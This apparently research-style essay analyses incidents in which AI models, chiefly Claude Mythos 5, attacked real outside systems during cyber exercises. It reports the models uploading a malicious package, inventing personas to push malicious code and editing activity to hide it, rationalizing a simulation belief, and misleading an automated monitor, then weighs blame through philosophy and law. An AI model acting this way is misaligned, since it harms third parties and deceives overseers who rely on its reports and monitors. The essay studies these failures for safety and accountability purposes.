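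The internal research model was deceived. Its prompt gave rise to a false belief, and its own biased reasoning sustained it. The strongest alternative explanation is that the drive to finish the task overpowered the model and the belief had no real effect on its actions. Its persistent search for substitute targets supports that explanation. But once it had clear evidence that its targets were real, it gave them up and looked for ones it could attack legitimately. An overpowered model would have found another reason to attack the same targets.

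### Claude Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions. It soon decided to upload a malicious package to a public software repository, and eventually succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Separate instances of Mythos 5, shown each action's output on its own, judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. Anthropic found that the model, in its original reasoning, had clearly labelled only three outputs, or 1%, as signs of a real system. The model had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the system was real for the remaining 27%.

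The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The separate instances had to answer the question, while the original model was busy with its task. The original model had also read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to start out believing it was in a simulation. Enough evidence against that belief should still overturn it. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new independent sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and after seven such signs they are 128 to 99 in favour of the real internet.

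Avoiding that result requires assuming that the simulation is good enough to reproduce every sign, in which case no sign is evidence of anything. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when security scanners installed its package and it assumed they were scripted actors. Security exercises often include realistic details, so the assumption isn't absurd, but a model that relies on it should test it. The internal research model ran tests, though badly, while Mythos 5 ran no systematic ones.

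The model's answers also changed as it became more committed. Shortly after it decided on the upload, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. Some 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it was near zero when the model uploaded the package. The figure then rose to about 40% after the model's context filled up for the second time and a summary replaced the earlier text. Evidence that the internet was real had accumulated throughout, so a model that was simply following the evidence would have acknowledged possible real effects more often as it went on.

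The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when it was told that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read. If the model honestly held a false belief, its answer shouldn't depend on who would read it. Anthropic takes the result as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. It doesn't consider the effect large, though, and calling the note private may simply invite speculation. The model's responses to being confronted are stronger evidence against an honest false belief. When it conceded some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it reverted to certainty that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, although the researchers'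 question contained no evidence to justify the change.

### When did correcting Mythos 5 work?

When Mythos 5 was restarted from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real system raised the share of restarts in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but didn't significantly change how often it acted outside the exercise. When restarted from an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of restarts, whether the added signs pointed to a real system, a simulation or neither. In some restarts it wrote that the system looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway.

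Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan. The two results fit a model that goes ahead as long as any innocent reading is possible. A cautious agent that thought its target might be real would have stopped much sooner.

Immediately after a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time. That rate fell to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity and to 40% after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. If it had been attacking because it was mistaken about the scope, the reminder should have corrected the mistake, even three turns later, because the text was still in its context. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

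The model's reasoning also misled an automated monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the statements about a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

### Reading activations as text

Anthropic also looked for a belief that the models hadn't written down. Its main tool was the natural language autoencoder, which compresses an activation into text and can rebuild the activation from that text. The text is a paragraph describing what the activation seems to represent. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text.

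Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that something was real, although the nearby reasoning contained no such language. Under the template lens, words of doubt such as "perhaps" were slightly more active in sentences about the simulation than in comparable sentences (11.6% of token positions against 8.2%). Of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless, 103 produced a stable description of rationalizing, such as building a justification for continuing.

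Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, because natural language autoencoders can confabulate, fluently describing things that the activation doesn't contain. The template lens is hard to interpret because it returns a score for one word at a time. The descriptions of rationalizing, such as "building a justification", may only reflect the text the model was writing, which did argue that its targets were simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. A description of a real payment page loading might mean that the page belonged to the outside world, or only that it worked.

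The same tools detected rationalization in the internal research model at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. They also detected it in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop. The comparison is useful, but ten answers are limited evidence that a model knew it should stop.

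### Would another model have made the same mistake?

The false statement in the prompt can't by itself account for what Mythos 5 did, because other models that read it held back more often. Anthropic restarted nine models from the same points in the original runs, for a single turn each. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back about 23% of the time. Most of the others held back between 53% and 67% of the time, the later Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 every time.

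In contrast, on the research model's transcript, Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and the research model almost never held back at the point where the attack on neighbouring systems began, while Mythos 5 did so about 38% of the time. By then, the context contained a long, careful argument that the systems were simulated, which seems to have misled even a model that had completely resisted the Mythos 5 transcript. This supports the view that the research model's context was more deceptive than Mythos 5's. However, giving a model a single turn after another model's actions is an unnatural test.

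One innocent explanation for Mythos 5's persistence is that it may have learned in training to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where that assumption is usually correct. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the ground that the website or application was simulated, and in those episodes it was. But the pressure to finish a task seems to be at least part of the cause. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more environments that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

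Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every such run, the model had written that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. It seems to have given up its belief that the situation was fake only where it had to, and kept the part that permitted the attack. The models were right that the situation was fake, so these runs can't show how they would treat real people.

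### The same model with deliberate internet access

AISI's incident did not involve the false statement about the internet. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, which was its standard practice at the time, and had not told them to stay off the open internet. It tested seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

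In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This cover-up is some evidence that the model knew the harm was real, but it is not conclusive, because the model called the people involved "personas" and may have thought that deceiving them was part of an exercise.

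The context was still misleading in other ways, as some task prompts wrongly ruled out the network that the intended solution needed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this flaw, the model tried to attack the prohibited route. But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the behaviour didn't require an impossible task either.

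*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October follow-up, contains the closest thing to a full correction test in any of these cases. The researchers restarted the model from a summary of its work, just before it submitted the malicious change. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25.

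So the facts changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, while an order mostly worked, as the correction test predicts for an overpowered model. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

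AISI's evidence of bias is also more specific than Anthropic's. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers use. Another was circular, since it assumed that the exercise must be solvable by this route and inferred that the designers must control the maintainer. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

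Mythos 5's reasons for stopping support the same conclusion. In 100 new simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six models. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this more often, so AISI couldn't tell whether they had better values or were just more alert to being watched.

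One plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's experiment, but 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Placement may explain much of this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read and watched the model for a few turns, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work and let the model run for up to 50 turns. If a scope reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, facts in a summary could easily lose theirs. AISI also counted preparing an attack as continuing it, which is a stricter standard for stopping.

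Mythos 5 is the only model here that looks more overpowered than deceived, with biased reasoning leading it to the belief it needed to continue. The strongest rival reading is that it was deceived all along, since its prompt, its training and the exercise itself all suggested a simulation, and it stopped when the truth was beyond dispute. That reading explains the package upload reasonably well but fits AISI's incident poorly, because the prompt there made no false claim about internet access and the model kept attacking after the researchers had corrected what it believed about the maintainer.

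For AISI's incident, the better alternative is that Mythos 5 was disconnected, meaning that it could judge the harm correctly when asked, but this judgment had little influence while it was working. AISI suggests a possible cause, which is that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. AISI's experiment can't distinguish this from a case in which the model registers the harm while working but the drive to finish the task is stronger, because asking the question may itself make the model consider the harm. Measuring the harm signal in the model's activations while it works, without asking it anything, would help to distinguish the two.

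## How does the diagnosis change who or what is to blame?

When Anthropic revised its diagnosis of the Claude incidents, it shifted part of the blame from the test environment to the models. Courts and philosophers make a similar judgment when they decide whether to excuse someone who has done harm.

### Ignorance and force

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people act involuntarily when something compels them or when they act because of ignorance. Compulsion requires a cause outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Sailors who throw cargo overboard in a storm are not compelled in this sense, because they choose to save the ship. Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" but closer to voluntary. He allows pardon for wrongs done under pressure that nobody could withstand, but thinks it absurd for people to blame an attraction they gave in to.

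For Aristotle, whether ignorance excuses an act depends on what the person didn't know. A mistake about particulars, such as thinking a sharp spear has a protective button on its tip, can excuse an act, but ignorance of what one ought to do can't. He also separates acting *because of* ignorance from acting *in* ignorance. A drunk man may act in ignorance, but drink explains his act better than ignorance does.

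A deceived model resembles the person who was wrong about the spear. The person in the wind has few counterparts among overpowered models. The closest is a model whose refusal direction researchers have removed, since they changed its activations directly. A jailbreak prompt works through tendencies the model acquired in training, such as following instructions, so it is more like the storm or the attraction.

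The law also treats the two excuses separately. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. Duress requires force, or a threat of force, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, in the University of Minnesota's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, is stricter about duress. The threat must be of death or serious bodily harm, and the person must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they are trying to avoid. A persona instruction involves neither force nor a threat of it.

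Involuntary intoxication is a closer legal analogy to jailbreaking. Under the Model Penal Code, involuntarily intoxicated people have a defence if they lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that their conduct was wrong or to conform to the law. A deceived model resembles someone who couldn't appreciate the wrong, and an overpowered model resembles someone who appreciated it but couldn't act accordingly.

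The standard of reasonable firmness also suggests that the pressure was not irresistible if comparable models refuse under the same prompt. Claude Mythos 5 has a weak excuse by that standard, because most other models held back more often when restarted from the same point.

### The innocent agent

A person who uses someone else to commit a crime is still liable for it. *Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, gives the 1840 English case of Michael. A mother handed her baby's nurse a vial of poison and called it medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the child's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

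*McAlevy v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 Virginia case published on FindLaw, is closer to a false claim of authorization. Victor McAlevy told an acquaintance, Daniel Swain, that his uncle had given him permission to get rid of some farm equipment. Swain paid about $400 and took it away. The equipment belonged to a relative who had not given permission. McAlevy argued that he had never moved it, but the appeals court upheld his larceny conviction because Swain had been his innocent agent.

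Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the instigator is the perpetrator, not an accessory (Williams, 1992, *Innocent Agency and Causation*). The doctrine can also cover nonhuman intermediaries. *Accomplice Liability*, a legal text, gives the example of a man who trains his dog to fetch a neighbour's newspaper; the man is the thief. The comparison with a jailbreak is imperfect because the dog's owner both trained and used it, while in a jailbreak a stranger uses a language model that a developer trained.

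The Australian rule applies whether the instigator tricked or threatened the other person, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the other person was innocent. If courts treated models the same way, a user who obtained the fraudulent bank message and sent it would be just as guilty whether the model was deceived or overpowered. The diagnosis matters more for what we conclude about the model and its developer.

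### Does a deceived model's act reveal bad values?

On one argument, an act reveals an agent's values only in light of what the agent thought it was doing. The deceived model thought it was writing a test message that a bank had ordered. That would have been acceptable, so a model with good values might have done the same. Alvarez and Littlejohn give a human parallel in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*: if you put sugar in the tea without knowing that someone had added arsenic to it, you should be excused.

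The argument can also be put in terms of evidence about the model's values. Suppose a model with good values would write the message 95% of the time when it believes the bank approved, and a model with bad values would always write it. The message then favours bad values by only 100 to 95. If the first model would comply with the plain request 2% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compliance favours bad values by 45 to 1.

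The act must have been acceptable on the facts as the model understood them. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who would have been guilty of a lesser offence "had the situation been as he supposed" is liable for that lesser offence. Likewise, a model that believed its message would cheat customers out of only a few dollars was mistaken about the size of the harm but still chose to help with a fraud.

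The mistake must also concern the facts. If a user persuades the model that cheating bank customers is fine, the model is wrong about what it ought to do, and Aristotle did not accept that kind of mistake as an excuse. Philosophers still disagree about this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Some hold that blameless moral ignorance excuses as fully as factual ignorance. Others reply that someone who knowingly hurts people shows contempt for their interests, whatever he believes about right and wrong. The second view is more useful to a developer, because if a user can argue a model out of a norm, the model never held it firmly.

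A factual mistake may still be negligent. Under the Model Penal Code, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their failure to notice it fell far below reasonable care. A monitor is deceived too easily if it approves risky actions because of an unsupported claim of authorization, as several monitors did in Hu's experiment.

Carelessness doesn't always reflect values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alessandra, who forgets her dog in a hot car while dealing with a crisis at her children's school. Some philosophers think she is to blame even though she cares about the dog. Similarly, a credulous model might care about harm but be bad at judging what it is told. Raising the stakes would help to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of concern, since a model that cares about harm should then require better evidence.

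Attackers often lie about having permission, and a model can learn this in training. A model that gives the user the benefit of the doubt is therefore taking a risk, not acting in simple ignorance. Guerrero, one of the philosophers the encyclopedia discusses, argues that people can be blameworthy for doing something when they are unsure whether it is permissible. The risk may still be reasonable, since honest security staff make the same requests, but taking it shows how the model weighs possible fraud against an unnecessary refusal.

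The developer can study past attacks and prepare for them, so it has less excuse than the model for being unprepared for a common lie. This increases the developer's blame without reducing the liar's.

### Beliefs held against the evidence

Biased reasoning is the hardest case for the argument, because the model helps produce its own mistake. Aristotle noted that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they are responsible for, including ignorance due to carelessness. Philosophers now call this culpable ignorance. It can start with what Holly Smith named a "benighting act", something a person does or fails to do that leaves them unaware that a later act is wrong. For example, someone might throw away a machine's manual unread and then injure another person with the machine. A model's equivalent might be skipping a check that would have shown its target was real.

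Philosophers disagree about when a benighting act is itself blameworthy. Volitionists hold that people are to blame for it only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if their ignorance of this came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. On this view, all blame must trace back to someone knowingly doing wrong, which would excuse a great many people. FitzPatrick replies that vices such as overconfidence, dismissiveness and laziness are enough for blame if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy objects that people who don't see these traits as vices have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them.

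The two views differ on Mythos 5, which dismissed nearly all the evidence that the internet was real. A volitionist would ask whether the model knew it was wrong to dismiss the evidence, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of being dishonest. On FitzPatrick's view, the dismissiveness would be enough to blame it, and other models showed more restraint, which suggests that Mythos 5 could reasonably have been expected to behave better.

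The law can accept that a person had a false belief and still find fault with it. Under the Model Penal Code, someone aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. In New Jersey, even an unreasonable mistake can rule out the state of mind an offence requires, according to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Ignorance or Mistake*. A person who has talked himself into a false belief may therefore lack knowledge but still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness or negligence.

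Aristotle says that a drunk man acts in ignorance but not because of ignorance, since his drunkenness causes what he does. The same is true of a model if its drive to finish a task produced both its false belief and its attack. Correcting the belief can test this. If the model then stops, it was attacking because of its mistake, even if biased reasoning led to the mistake. If it finds another excuse to continue, the mistake did not cause the attack, and the attack counts against the model's values.

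The argument is therefore a much stronger defense against blame for a deceived model that weighed the evidence fairly and made a factual mistake than for one that was biased toward the false conclusion.

### Does an overpowered model have the right values?

Weakness of will is acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgment. Some researchers' descriptions of overpowered models resemble it, but the comparison fits only if the model judges that, all things considered, it should refuse, and then helps anyway. A model that recognizes a message as harmful but ranks helpfulness higher isn't weak-willed, because it is acting on its priorities. A few cases come close to weakness of will, such as the one where the model wrote in its reasoning trace that making a substance was illegal and not worth the risk, then gave an answer that helped.

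#### Right values with a weak link to action

On one view, such a model has the right values, but they don't reliably control what it does. Donald Davidson thought this happens in people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains. In his account, someone can conclude that the balance of reasons favours one option without reaching the unconditional judgment that leads to action. J. L. Austin gave the example of a diner who calmly takes two portions of a shared ice-cream dessert, against principles he still holds and without any irresistible urge.

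The main objection is that a model may classify something as harmful without having a value against it, just as a thief can tell theft from purchase. Defenders can reply that steering experiments show that recognizing harm normally affects how some models act. In those models, harm recognition therefore has the role we would expect a value to have, and the jailbreak interferes with it.

#### A value that doesn't guide action isn't held

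R. M. Hare took the opposite view. He thought the surest way to learn a person's moral principles was to study what the person did. In his view, anyone who sincerely accepts that they ought to do something does it if they can. Someone who says "I know I ought to" and doesn't is either unable to or is using "ought" in an "inverted-commas" sense, to report what other people would say.

Hare's second explanation is more plausible for language models than for most people, because models are trained on so many human moral judgments. When a model writes "this is harmful" and then complies anyway, it may only be predicting what a responsible writer would say. On Hare's view, the model's compliance is better evidence of its values than its warning is.

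One objection to Hare is that a model which refuses 99% of harmful requests seems to have some value against harm, and one lapse shouldn't erase it. A defender of Hare can answer that the value has exceptions. For example, the model might be against helping with fraud except when it is playing a criminal. If it reliably makes that exception, saying that it has good values but only weakly acts on them just describes the same behaviour in a more flattering way.

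This reply works better for persona jailbreaks than for optimized suffixes. A persona could give a model different norms, so "except in this role" makes sense as an exception. A failed link better describes what happens with optimized suffixes, because an agent couldn't intelligibly value "except after this string of gibberish". Hare could agree, because he excuses people who are psychologically unable to do what they judge right, as he thought Medea was.

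The two views also lead to different predictions about repair. If the values are sound and only the link is weak, a small repair should restore refusal even in situations it didn't cover. If the value is missing in those situations, developers would probably have to teach it case by case. A little safety training worked on one self-jailbreaking model, which fits a weak link, although such training can also teach something new. A better test would be to train a model against one persona and check whether it also refuses under very different ones.

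Richard Holton proposed a different account of weakness of will that may be easier to test. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes his view that the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions, not acts against one's better judgment. An agent would be weak-willed in this sense if it wrote a plan to stay within scope and later dropped that plan for no good reason. Researchers can look for such a plan in a transcript without first settling what the model values.

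### Causal, diagnostic and moral blame

"Who is to blame?" can mean at least three things. Causal blame goes to whatever made the harm happen, diagnostic blame to whatever is faulty and needs repair, and moral blame to whoever deserves censure. These often fall on different people or things. In a crash, for example, causal and diagnostic blame can fall on a faulty brake, and moral blame on a mechanic who knew about it.

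The user who asks for the bank message is always a cause of it, even if a lie told along the way had no effect. Moral blame depends on what the user knew and intended, not on the model's activations. An employee who believes a manager's false claim of approval and passes it on is another innocent agent.

The **developer** is also a cause, since it trained and released the model. How much it is morally to blame depends on what it could have foreseen and what precautions were reasonable. The Model Penal Code denies the defence of duress to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable. By analogy, a developer that knowingly releases a model with a serious and easily repaired weakness can't put all the blame on the user who exploits it.

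The diagnosis helps the developer most as a guide to repairs, which may involve more than retraining the model. If users deceive the model with claims it can't check, the developer could add ways to verify those claims or limit what the model will do based on unverified ones.

The **model** is a cause of the harm because it wrote the message, and the diagnosis identifies what kind of fault it has. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith trace most unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. A deceived model's problem is usually limited knowledge. An overpowered model could have either of the other two faults, and Hare and Davidson disagree about which.

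### Can anyone blame a model?

Many people would object that a model can't deserve blame. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that under current American law an AI system is property, has no legal duties, and can't have the guilty mind that most crimes require. Courts also tend to look for the person behind the software. The law blog Internet Cases reports that in a narrow decision in August 2026, a federal appeals court treated the users of Perplexity's AI browser as the people accessing Amazon's website, and the browser as their tool.

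Aristotle's account is also hard to apply to a model because he called an act done in ignorance involuntary only if the person later felt pain and regret about it. In the Virginia case, Swain returned the equipment after he learned the truth. A model could similarly stop, warn the person affected and try to undo the damage. That would be useful evidence about its values, but it wouldn't show that the model felt anything.

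The objection works against moral blame, at least until there is better evidence that models can feel regret or deserve anything, but not against causal or diagnostic blame. The argument about values needs only diagnostic blame. Philosophers similarly distinguish attributing an act to someone's character from holding them accountable for it. Developers can call a model reckless, meaning that it reliably takes unjustified risks, without resenting or punishing it.

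The law can also use such attributions without treating the model as a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts infer intent, and sometimes assign it, to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never been a simple report of mental states. They would use existing rules for agents and employees to attribute the conduct of AI systems to the people and companies responsible. Mukherjee and Chang similarly want courts to use a system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of human choices.

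Talk of a model's character might distract from its developer's responsibility. A critique in Lawfare argues that Anthropic's constitution encourages readers to think of Claude as having a human's moral character, and that this affects how people assign responsibility. But a diagnosis that blames the model shouldn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. If a model is reckless, its developer is more responsible, because the developer trained it.

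### Four cases

The table assumes the user wants to cause harm and uses the most likely diagnosis for each kind of case, although individual models vary.

| Case | Likely diagnosis | User | Developer | What the act suggests about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona jailbreak | Overpowered | Moral blame for seeking the harm | Should have tested refusal in character | Weak link to action, or values that don't extend to the role |
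| Disguised request | Deceived, at least until the answer begins | Moral blame, including for hiding the harm | Gap in what the model learned to recognize | Little about its values, unless it notices the harm and continues |
| Believed false authorization | Deceived | Moral blame, including for the lie | Blame if an unverified claim unlocks too much | Nothing bad if the belief was reasonable; otherwise too credulous |
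| Self-supplied excuse | Biased reasoning | Moral blame for the request, but not for the excuse | Training may have favoured compliance over judgment | Probably a fault in its priorities, especially if it replaces a corrected excuse |

The last row changes most if the user is innocent. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody with a guilty mind used the agents as instruments, so nobody is culpable under the innocent-agent doctrine. The user's request was too general to make the user responsible for the copying, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. By contrast, *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that the chain from request to result is short and transparent when a chat model drafts an email. A court would therefore have the most trouble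 finding a person to blame when an agent supplies its own excuse in the middle of a long task, and this is also when the developer's choices about training and supervision matter most.
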